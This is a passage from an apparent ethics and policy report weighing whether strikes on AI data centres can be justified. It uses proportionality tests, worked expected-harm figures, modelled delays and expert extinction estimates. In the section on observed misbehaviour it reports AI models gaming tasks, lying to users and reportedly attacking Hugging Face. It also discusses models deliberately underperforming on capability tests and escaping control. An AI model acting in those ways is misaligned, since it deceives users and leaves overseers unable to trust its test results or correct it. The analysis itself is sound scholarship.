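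Moffet and Travers go further in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* and call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. They think even a data centre with some military customers may be off limits to missiles, because missiles cannot be aimed at only the military servers. They had too little information to judge the American and Israeli bombing of at least two data centres in Tehran a few days later.

By contrast, President Zelensky explained Ukraine's attacks on Russian data centres as retaliation, telling journalists that Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres and "we hit back". Russian forces damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies from late September, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox.'* (2026). Ukraine then struck Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. A drone attack on 8 October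 shut down its data centre in Sasovo without hurting anyone, and Benson's *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (2026) reports serious damage at two more sites within days. The failures spread to digital wallets, airport websites and glucose monitors, according to DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026).

Retaliation is a poor legal ground for the strikes because the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Each side therefore had to show that the buildings it hit were serving the other's military. Milanovic and Schmitt (2026) examine both sides' justifications in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*. According to a summary of their article on a pro-Russian news site (Коледа, 2026, *ВСУ нарушают международное право ударами по дата-центрам России*), they wrote that Ukraine's strikes could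 breach humanitarian law because Ukraine had not confirmed any military use. The site's headline goes further and says the strikes do violate international law.

The legal arguments about these attacks concerned how the buildings were supporting an enemy's armed forces at the time. Nobody defended the attacks by arguing that a model might become dangerous. The Yandex sites that were struck housed the company's three supercomputers, but Russia is years behind the United States and China in AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

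Under the law, a building's intended use can make it a military objective. According to the Just Security analysis, this requires near certainty that the military will use the building. The analysis also concludes that a data centre that no longer has any military role is not a military objective just because it once trained a model that an army now uses. In wartime, then, an enemy could probably lawfully bomb a data centre while it was training a weapons system. This reasoning does not extend to a commercial model that might escape, because the model's makers do not intend any army to use it, and an accident that kills people on every side does not contribute to anyone's military action.

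Moreover, the wars in the Gulf and Ukraine had already begun, whereas a state that bombed a foreign company's training run in peacetime would have to justify starting one. The Just Security analysis explicitly leaves aside whether Iran was entitled to use force against the Emirates and Bahrain.

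## How much harm a strike would actually avert

Even if a state can show that a training run wrongs the people it endangers, and its critics agree to measure force by expected harm, the state should credit a strike only with the part of the danger it removes. Defenders of strikes often weigh the whole catastrophe against a ruined building instead.

In the earlier example, Ben's careless storage of petrol had an expected harm of two deaths. If Ana drains some of his cans and halves the chance of an explosion, she has averted one expected death. But if Ben refills the cans the next morning, she has averted almost nothing.

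### The test and a worked example

A strike passes the test of expected harm if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > w × (D + q × W)

On the left, p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if nobody strikes, p₁ is the chance after a strike, and L is the number of lives at stake. On the right, D is the number of people the strike kills directly, q is the chance that it starts a wider war, and W is the number of people that war would kill. The multiplier w allows for the common view that killing people is worse than failing to save them, and setting w to 1 counts the two equally.

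The figures in this example are illustrative. L is 8.2 billion, roughly everyone now alive, and leaves out future generations. If a strike lowered the chance that all these people die by one percentage point, it would save 82 million lives in expectation. Suppose it also had a 3 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed two billion people, which comes to 60 million expected deaths. The direct deaths are negligible by comparison. If w is 1, the strike passes, but small changes to the inputs would reverse the result.

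| Fall in risk | w | Expected lives saved | Weighted expected deaths | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1 | 82 million | 60 million | Yes |
| Half a point | 1 | 41 million | 60 million | No |
| 1 point | 3 | 82 million | 180 million | No |
| 3 points | 3 | 246 million | 180 million | Yes |

The strike breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.73 percentage points when w is 1, or about 2.2 points when w is 3. Nobody can estimate a strike's effect on that chance so finely.

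The required fall in risk depends heavily on the size of the war. In the earlier calculation, where retaliation killed only ten million people, a fall of about one in 80,000 was enough. A general nuclear war, at the odds used here, makes the required fall nearly 600 times larger. The number of lives at stake therefore decides the question only if retaliation would be limited.

The starting level of risk affects the result only by limiting how far the risk can fall. If a run had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, removing the whole risk would save only 8.2 million expected lives, so the strike in this example could not pass the test.

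### How much more killing weighs

Two of McMahan's examples suggest how large w might be. He thinks it would be disproportionate to destroy a military target if this saved 20 civilians but unavoidably killed 10 others, so w must be at least 2. In another example, which he admits is artificially precise, he supposes that one may kill five innocent people, but not six, as a side effect of saving 100. That would put w between about 17 and 20. Even at 17, the strike would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 12 points.

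In those cases the defender's own weapon kills the bystanders. In a wider war, the other side's missiles would cause most of the deaths, and McMahan thinks such deaths count for somewhat less. He imagines a state fighting a just war when the enemy threatens to destroy the capital of the state's ally with a nuclear weapon unless the state stops. In his view, the state cannot ignore those deaths, because it knows that fighting on will lead to them, but they count for less because the enemy would do the killing.

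Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, considers how far such a discount could go. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave NATO a just cause, but most people think fighting would have been terribly wrong because it risked global nuclear war. If we ignored every death resulting from someone else's wrongful choice, NATO could have fought even knowing that nuclear war would follow. Hurka finds this very hard to accept. One possible compromise discounts a harm when the enemy's choice only makes our own act more damaging, as when a government fails to repair bombed waterworks, but not when the enemy starts a new harmful process, such as a missile attack. Hurka does not choose between the possible views.

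On that compromise, retaliation for a strike on a data centre would count in full. The case for a discount also assumes that the retaliation is wrongful, which is doubtful if the attacked state is entitled to defend people who are not liable to harm. If w is 3, the one-point strike would pass only with a discount of more than half.

The likelihood of each death may matter too. The philosopher Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent person is worse when the killing was more likely. He imagines a demolition worker who checks a building carefully, knows there is still a 1 per cent chance that someone is inside, and destroys it, killing a man trapped there. On his view, killing the man would have been worse if she had thought it much more likely that someone was inside. If Lazar is right, one value of w is too simple, because the death of a guard whom the attacker is almost certain to kill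 should weigh more than a death in a war that will probably not happen.

### Which effects count

On Hurka's view of proportionality, a benefit counts in favour of a war only if it belongs to the war's just causes, but nearly every kind of harm counts against it. Causing a recession would therefore make a war less proportionate, though ending one would not make it more so. McMahan (2014) explains the reasoning for restricting benefits: if only certain goods can justify the killing in a war, other goods cannot help to make the war proportionate.

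A government that bombs a rival's data centre may also gain a lead in AI, new customers for its own companies and a chance to test its weapons. It cannot count these benefits in the strike's favour, but it must count the damage to hospitals and businesses that lose computing, and the delay to medical research. McMahan would give lost cures less weight than deaths from bombs. In one of his examples, a strike saves 20 civilians but kills ten enemy soldiers who also work as medics, and ten patients die because nobody can operate on them. He thinks this strike is proportionate, but that it would not be if the bombs had killed ten civilians directly.

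Hurka also distinguishes sufficient just causes from contributing ones. Resisting aggression is sufficient to justify a war. Disarming an enemy and deterring future aggressors are contributing causes, which a state may count only when it already has a sufficient one. A strike might frighten other developers into stopping, which could reduce the risk more than the loss of the chips would. Under this distinction, a government may count that benefit only if the training run already gave it a sufficient cause for force. Hurka notes that if disarmament is only a contributing cause, Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor was wrong, which is the opposite of McMahan's verdict.

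Some losses do not count even as contributing causes. Hurka thinks that if a country harms the world economy by exercising its legal rights, for example by ending its own oil exports, preventing that harm adds nothing to the case for war. Much the same applies to a government that fears losing its industries to better foreign AI.

p₀ also needs care, because it describes a world in which nobody strikes. Mellow (2006), in *Counterfactuals and the proportionality criterion*, argues that the comparison with that world must include a moral qualification. The reason, according to *Proportionality and Necessity*, is that a state cannot make a destructive war proportionate by pointing out that it would otherwise fight an even worse one. Similarly, a government may not inflate p₀ by planning to rush its own AI system without safety checks if it does not bomb its rival's. It must compare the strike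 with a future in which it behaves acceptably itself.

### Adding up small chances

Even if the calculation includes the right effects, it may be wrong to multiply each by its probability and add up the results. Tomlin (2019) argues in *Subjective proportionality* that simply comparing expected harm with expected good is flawed when defenders are unsure what they face.

One reason for doubt is that many slight risks can add up to a large number of expected deaths, yet may not justify killing to prevent them. Hurka points out that even a million people would not be justified in killing someone to save themselves from being tickled. If a strike spared each person on Earth a one-in-a-billion chance of death, it would save about eight lives in expectation, but no individual would have much of a complaint if the state held back. One reply is that extinction is unlike tickling because everyone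 would lose everything at once. A fall of one percentage point in the risk would also matter to each person, since few people would accept an extra one-in-a-hundred chance of death as trivial.

Looking at individuals also shows who bears the risk. In the worked example, if a nuclear war killed people evenly across the world, each person would gain one percentage point of safety from AI and lose about 0.73 points to the risk of war. Everyone would have some reason to accept the strike. But suppose all two billion deaths fell among the 2.5 billion people in and around the warring countries. Each of them would face a 2.4 per cent chance of dying in the war for the same one-point gain, while the other 5.7 billion would get that gain without the risk. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, but in the second the 2.5 billion could reasonably object that others were being made safer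 by putting them in danger.

### How long a strike would delay development

So far this report has assumed that a strike would reduce the risk. Realistically, bombing a data centre would only delay training, because people would still know how to train models and the owners could buy more chips.

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long a strike would delay a country's development of superintelligence. The modeller assumed that superintelligence requires a set amount of *effective* computation, which is physical computation adjusted for better algorithms. The modeller then projected how fast American and Chinese computing would grow and how fast algorithms would improve, which depends partly on computing because researchers with more chips can run more experiments. To simulate a strike, the modeller removed a large part of one country's computing and recalculated when that country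 would reach the required amount. Some versions also cut the supply of new chips or repeated the attacks.

The resulting delay was roughly one to five years, and no more than three in any scenario where the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. The delays are limited mainly because developers install more computing each year than the year before, so new chips soon make up for the lost ones. Researchers also continue to improve their algorithms on whatever hardware survives.

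The attacked state can recover much of the lost time by pooling its remaining chips. In the model, the government gives the leading company nine-tenths of these chips and of all later ones, and the company uses them all for AI research instead of serving customers. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium-sized attack. After a lighter attack, the company could have more computing power for research than it would have had without one, so the strike might bring superintelligence closer.

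These estimates rest on a chain of forecasts that could be wrong in either direction. The modeller assumed that the attacked state would keep building at the planned pace, but investors and insurers might refuse to pay for data centres that are likely to be bombed, which would lengthen the delay. The delay would also be longer if AI sped up AI research less than the modeller assumed. On the other hand, the modeller took the destruction as given, and a real attack on a nuclear-armed country could fail.

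An early strike would delay development the most, but it would come when there is the least evidence that superintelligence is coming. By the time the evidence is strong, the developers will already have most of the chips they need in place. A delay of several years would also require a large campaign across the other country, which would kill more people and carry a greater risk of war than a raid on one remote building. It would be a mistake to combine the campaign's reduction in risk with the raid's lower chance of war.

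### What the extra time is worth

A delay makes extinction less likely only if something changes before development resumes. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent, a strike delays superintelligence by two years, and each year of research on controlling such systems removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The risk then falls by 1.9 points to 8.1 per cent. This saves about 156 million expected lives, which easily outweighs the 60 million expected deaths if w is 1. If the research is only a quarter as productive, the risk falls by just under half a point, which is too little to outweigh those deaths.

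Even then the delay would have some value, because people would be alive for those two years. Postponing a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies by two years adds an expected 1.64 billion years of life across the world's population. But if each person killed in a nuclear war lost 40 years of life, the 60 million expected deaths would mean a loss of 2.4 billion years.

It is also unclear who would use the delay for safety work. A state that had just lost its data centres would probably move its leading project into protected sites under military control and hurry to build whatever would prevent another attack. Its engineers might take more risks as a result. In that case p₁ would be higher than p₀, and the strike would increase the expected deaths from a catastrophe as well as killing people itself. The attacker might also neglect safety work and use the delay to extend its own lead.

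The delay from a strike is worth most under a working treaty like the one Yudkowsky proposes, because a single secret training run might then be the only thing reducing the time left for safety research. In a race, another project may soon reach the same point, so one strike would hardly change the risk.

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction can say that the threat of sabotage is meant to make carrying it out unnecessary. If a threat succeeded nine times out of ten, the expected deaths from the strike itself would fall from 60 million to 6 million. A government that stopped voluntarily might also stop for longer than one that had been bombed. But a standing threat creates a risk of war through false alarms, which must also be counted. Mazarr doubts that the threat would work, because neither the United States nor China could destroy enough of the other's AI industry without nuclear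 weapons. He adds that a country that reached superintelligence quickly could prevent the attack.

### Comparing a strike with the best alternative

A strike that is better than doing nothing may still be wrong because another option would be better. Hurka treats last resort as this kind of comparison, in which we do the same calculation for every alternative and permit war only if it has the best net result.

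In the worked example, with w at 1, the strike saves a net 22 million lives in expectation. Suppose that inspections and mutual guarantees would lower the risk from AI by only 0.4 percentage points, saving about 33 million lives in expectation. If they also added a 0.2 per cent chance of the same war, that would lose 4 million, leaving a net gain of about 29 million. The strike would then be unnecessary, even though it would remove more than twice as much of the danger from AI. But if the strike lowered the risk by three points, its net gain would be much larger than theirs.

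This method does not require a state to try everything else first. Hurka quotes Walzer's complaint that "we can never reach lastness", since someone can always send another diplomatic note. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, makes a similar point about individuals. In his example, a defender can shoot an attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving his own life, or try to disarm her, with a 0.5 chance. If necessity meant using the least harmful method that might work, he would have to try to disarm her, even if the chance were 0.1. Lazar rejects this rule because it ignores the defender's interests.

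Lazar also judges necessity by the evidence a reasonable defender would have. Shooting an attacker is still necessary in this sense if a hidden button under the desk would have raised a barrier but the defender could not have known about the button. A government can plead ignorance of alternatives only if it has seriously looked for them.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and so give them less reason to start a preventive war. Since a promise alone is easy to make, they look for ways to make it believable. The government could make the commitment publicly, so that breaking it would damage its reputation at home and abroad. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI models should behave. Or it could give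 what they call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy a rival state.

Patell and Guest acknowledge two serious difficulties. If AI made the United States overwhelmingly powerful, the gains from breaking its promise might exceed any penalty. Its aims could also change if a new government took over or the same leaders became more aggressive as dominance came within reach. If rivals were certain that the United States would gain such power and wanted to abuse it, these measures would probably not reassure them enough. But real governments are uncertain about both, and about whether AI can give any country that much power. The measures only have to reduce their fear enough that they would not risk a war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest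 object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider how a state might build that trust.

Mazarr's plan of assurance, better intelligence and resilience depends more on a forecast. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, with no moment when one country gains absolute power. The first serious dangers would be separate incidents, such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen, an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure or a system that escapes control and does limited harm. Bombing a rival's data centres would not help much against these. If automated research suddenly accelerated, there might be too little time to prepare, and Mazarr's plan would look much weaker.

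Frelinger and Mueller try not to rely on a particular forecast. They want the United States to prepare for the arrival of AGI whatever course it takes, partly by developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is not meant to slow AI development.

All three proposals address domination by a rival better than they address loss of control. A government's promise not to conquer anyone does not bind an AI it does not control. Resilience might contain a small accident but would do little against a system capable of killing everyone. Mazarr also suggests hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them from a first strike, which could make a dangerous system harder to find and shut down. Against loss of control, the alternatives that matter most are inspections, verified limits on training, agreed kill switches and a joint pause for safety research.

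Spending on safety research belongs in the comparison too. Hurka would not compare a war with the good the same money could do as development aid, because aid does not serve the war's just cause. Oberman (2017) disagrees, arguing in *War and poverty* that failing to help the poor can sometimes count against a war. But safety research has the same aim as the strike, so even Hurka's narrower view would include it.

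Most of these alternatives take time, and a negotiation that fails may leave the developers with a finished model. Hurka's method allows for this, because any harm that results from trying an alternative and failing counts against that alternative. A state could also begin with talks and keep a strike in reserve. A later strike might delay the developers less, but the state would learn more about how dangerous the run was and whether the other government was willing to stop it.

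## How speculative a harm can be and still justify force

The probabilities in the worked examples so far have been illustrative. A government planning to bomb a data centre would need a real estimate of the danger. Since people would die partly because of that estimate, it would have to be well supported as well as large.

### The evidence behind a probability

Suppose a fire inspector finds from the records of a thousand garages like Ben's that one in twenty exploded. Ana's cousin, who has read a lot about petrol but has never seen a fire, also guesses one in twenty. Both estimates give an expected harm of two deaths, but the inspector would need a lot of new evidence to change hers, while the cousin might change his after one look inside the garage. The cousin's guess is a good enough reason for Ana to ask Ben to show her round, but few people would let her hurt him because of it.

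Judges have faced a similar question about lethal force. In 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA. Their superiors had told them that the three had left a bomb in a parked car and could set it off by pressing a button. The car contained no bomb, and the three were unarmed. In the McCann case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this. It still held, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong and had presented working hypotheses to the soldiers as certainties. The judgment makes officials answerable for hiding how uncertain they are, though it sets no minimum probability for lethal force.

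### What experts estimate

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. The same day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), posted an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, Hubinger also said that current models carry little risk. He is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, which he said nobody had yet found a way to align.

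Other researchers gave higher figures that autumn. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) puts Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70 per cent within three years. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

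These figures are estimates of different things. Irving set no time limit, and Williams assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. A government considering a strike needs to know the chance of catastrophe if it does not strike, and other governments might still regulate AI in that case. The conditions also change as people repeat the numbers. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds the condition "without proper safeguards" to Hubinger's figure. Shendruk, who criticises the figure, restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030, although Hubinger's decade runs to 2036.

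In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 who replied. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers, so the expected harm depends heavily on how one combines the answers. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of those surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance of consequences as serious as extinction.

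The answers also depend on who replies and how the question is worded. When the organisers of the Harvard event asked their audience a slightly different version of the question, the median answer was around 50 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's capabilities, and that wording can substantially change the results. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 AI models from 33 developers instead of people. The models learned from what people have written, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

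*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that in the newest survey of researchers, which concerned policy, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This shows that the worry is no longer a fringe one, but it doesn't show how likely the respondents think a catastrophe is, since someone can favour a slowdown because of a 1 per cent risk or a 50 per cent one.

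Sceptics object to putting numbers on the danger at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, says that a risk estimate needs a defined hazard and that "AI" is too imprecise to be one. He also asks what outcomes could be about as bad as extinction. A researcher who expects AI to take power but leave people alive could count that as similarly bad and answer the survey question with a high probability, so it would be a mistake to multiply that answer by 8.2 billion deaths.

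The sceptics are right that estimates of the risk are personal judgments and not measurements. But this does not make the danger small, since a person who puts it at one in 10,000 has no better track record. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view. He still agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, on the grounds that cutting the risk by 0.1 per cent would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is a reasonable position for someone who cannot tell how large the risk is. If the risk turns out to be imaginary, some mathematicians will have wasted their time, whereas a government that bombed a data centre for the same reason would have killed people for nothing.

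### Observed misbehaviour and inferred catastrophe

The experts' estimates combine observed behavior of AI systems with predictions about systems that do not exist. Häggström (2025) sets out the reasoning in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A machine far better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world is possible, and developers may build one fairly soon. Unless they align its goals with human values, it may put other goals ahead of human welfare.

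Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds support for the last claim in both theory and evidence. The orthogonality thesis holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any final goal would give a capable system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. The evidence is that current systems misbehave despite their developers' efforts. Scher and colleagues note that models exploit unintended ways of completing a task and lie to their users. In 2026, AI models also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Coxon described the attack as a warning to the laboratories.

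This misbehaviour is good evidence that current training methods do not reliably produce the goals that developers want, but much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction. Extinction would require that much more capable systems arrive, that they still have the wrong goals, that people fail to notice or correct them in time, and that the systems then defeat everyone who resists. If each of these four steps has a 60 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of extinction is about 13 per cent. At 80 per cent per step it is about 41 per cent, and at 40 per cent it is under 3 per cent. People who have seen the same experiments can therefore reach very different estimates without anyone making an obvious error.

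Hubinger's two statements are consistent because he can think that today's models have faults but cannot do irreversible damage, and that their successors might. His estimate gives governments a reason to prepare for self-improving AI, but almost no reason to bomb a run that is producing another model much like the current ones. To use his figure to justify attacking a particular data centre, a government would need evidence that the run there was likely to start or complete the process he fears.

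Testing the models may not provide that evidence. Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will face, and that a clever model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Testers could trust the result only if they already knew the model was not deceiving them. This weakens a developer's claim that test results prove safety, but it also makes an attacker's case harder to establish, because a model that passed every test might be harmless or might be hiding dangerous abilities.

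Häggström compares the situation with the first nuclear explosion in 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and concluded that this was very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead anyway. Those physicists had well-tested equations for much of what they were trying to predict, while nobody has anything comparable for the behaviour of a superintelligence.

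### Who pays for avoiding a 10 per cent risk

The argument in the draft treaty paper does not need a precise estimate of the chance of extinction. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance unacceptable, and think that tolerating it would be wholly inconsistent with how we manage other risks. They say that the nuclear industry and many other fields take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

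A one in 2,000 chance of an accident that would kill about 4,100 people amounts to about two expected deaths. A 10 per cent chance of human extinction amounts to 820 million. If the 10 per cent estimate were a hundred times too high, the expected deaths would still be 8.2 million, so the comparison holds even if the estimate is very poor. It is hard to rebut as an argument for regulating AI companies strictly.

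Häggström makes a similar point with a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, at a 1 per cent risk of killing the passenger and his family. Any sane passenger would refuse, and it would be odd to accept worse odds for the whole of humanity.

The argument does not easily apply to a strike, because the burdens fall on different people. The owner of a nuclear plant pays for the extra safety systems and passes some of the cost on to customers, who get the electricity. A strike would harm guards, technicians and perhaps millions of people in a war, most of whom had no say in the training run and little to gain from it. Similarly, the passenger's right to refuse the jump does not imply a right to stop the taxi by pushing a bus into its path.

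A closer comparison would be a dangerous plant in another country. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Lithuania had two reactors at Ignalina of the same basic type as the one that exploded at Chernobyl. The European Union considered them unsafe, made their closure a condition of Lithuania's membership and helped pay for it. The second reactor shut down in 2009. A defender of strikes can reply that a reactor accident would not kill everyone and that this method took years. Even so, the nuclear industry's caution is a precedent for pressure and payment, and Scher and colleagues need another argument to justify missile strikes.

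Two of Häggström's own principles also count against a strike. He says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system, because they create that risk. By the same rule, a government should have to show that its strike is unlikely to start a catastrophic war. He also wants democratic consent to the companies' plans, through elections in which well-informed voters decide, since giving every person a veto would block any large project. No electorate has voted on whether to risk nuclear war over a data centre, and the people nearest the target would have no vote in the attacking country's elections.

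Some people would accept a small risk of extinction for AI's potential benefits. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter". According to Häggström, Aaronson puts his own at 2 per cent, partly because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because after 35 releases at 2 per cent each, humanity would have a slightly less than even chance of having survived. The risk from repeated strikes also accumulates. If each strike carried the 3 per cent chance of nuclear war assumed earlier, a policy that led to 23 of them would make such a war more likely than not.

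### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Some arguments for action would work even if the chance of catastrophe were close to zero, which should make us suspicious of them. The best-known illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal into handing over his wallet. He claims to have magical powers and promises to repay Pascal in days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver at one in ten quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected return is 100 happy days, while the money in the wallet is worth only one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and gives him the wallet.

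However sceptical Pascal becomes, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to outweigh his doubt. The original mugger claims magical powers. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub who wants a free pint appeals instead to the size of humanity's possible future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who he is or where in Germany to find him. A president who takes Bostrom's reasoning about humanity's future literally may conclude that he should kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

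If the president counts only people now alive, he can't justify the attack. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to about 8,200 expected deaths, far fewer than Germany's 84 million or so inhabitants. The result changes if he counts future generations. Häggström's 2025 paper cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is equivalent to losing ten billion lives, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. The attack would pass the test of expected harm even if killing a person counted a hundred times as much as failing to save one.

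### Counting future generations

Many people who write about extinction count future lives because they are longtermists, who believe that improving the far future is one of the most important things we can do. The philosopher Émile Torres attacks this view in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres quotes a calculation by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that if there are 10¹⁴ lives to come, reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is as valuable as saving a million lives. Greaves and MacAskill discuss the concern about tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021).

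This greatly affects the case for strikes. In the earlier worked example, a strike had a 3 per cent chance of starting a war that killed two billion people, or 60 million expected deaths. The table shows how far the strike must lower the risk of extinction to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes, assuming that all deaths count equally and that the war itself cannot cause extinction.

| Lives lost if humanity dies out | Fall in risk needed to break even |
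|---|---|
| 8.2 billion (everyone now alive) | 1 in 137 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 1 in 170 million |

A government could always argue that its strike had lowered the risk by one in 170 million, and no evidence could show otherwise, so the calculation no longer limits the use of force.

But a nuclear war might also end humanity. If the chance that it does is one in 1,000, the strike adds about one in 33,000 to the risk of extinction, and it must reduce the risk from AI by more than that. The number of future people makes almost no difference to this comparison, because it multiplies both risks. Häggström objects similarly to the president's plan, because annihilating Germany would probably raise the risk of extinction through nuclear war by more than one in a million.

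This correction restores a limit, but a strange one. The 60 million expected deaths among people now alive are only about 0.02 per cent of the total expected loss, so the calculation would barely change if the war killed four billion people instead of two. Someone who finds that intolerable must give extra weight to people who already exist, or hold that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. In 2016 Häggström took the second view, writing that there are things one cannot do however much future value is at stake. By 2025 he considered future generations an "impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI, because the danger to people now alive is reason enough.

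### The reply that the estimates are not tiny

Most people who worry about AI say that Pascal's mugging does not apply to them. Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007, and *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* points out that he presented it as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice. In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Haydn Belfield notes that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. Belfield thinks that good policies, such as arms control, could reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 per cent. He adds that the Germany case is a standard objection to every theory that judges acts only by their consequences, and that longtermists need not hold such a theory.

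The reply works for arms control or safety research. A one-in-ten chance of dying is worrying without any exotic mathematics, and even the 5 per cent given by the median researcher in surveys is far higher than the chance that Pascal's mugger will keep his promise. The reply is less successful for strikes, because the case for a strike depends on how much risk it removes. A strike with a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting a 10 per cent risk lowers the probability of catastrophe by only one in 10,000, so defending it again means multiplying a small probability by billions of lives.

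In Pascal's mugging, Pascal chooses the probability himself and the mugger can change only the prize. A president who relies on an intelligence agency for both the probability of a catastrophe and its size has less protection, because an agency that wants a strike can report a probability of 10 per cent as easily as one in a million. Outsiders could not check either estimate without knowing how the agency arrived at it.

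### Precaution against the run and against the war

If nobody can estimate the probabilities well, a government might appeal to the precautionary principle instead of multiplying probability by harm. Under the mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for inaction but does not specify which measures to take. A stronger version would prohibit any activity that might cause grave harm, including a training run that might produce superintelligence, until somebody proves it safe.

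The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the mild version but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong one forbids everything, including the precautions it requires. For example, keeping a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. He thinks people overlook this because they focus on one danger and forget the dangers of guarding against it. Similarly, a strike on a nuclear-armed country's data centre might cause a catastrophic war, and nobody can prove that it won't, so the strong version forbids the strike as well as the training run.

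In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson divides the principle into a damage condition, which sets how bad the possible harm must be, a knowledge condition, which sets how good the evidence must be, and a remedy. He criticises the version in which the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough, because it resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case there is an infinite reward. Just as one can imagine another god who punishes believers, one can imagine the remedy causing a catastrophe. His analysis suggests requiring better evidence than bare possibility and rejecting any remedy that meets the same damage and knowledge conditions as the activity it is meant to stop.

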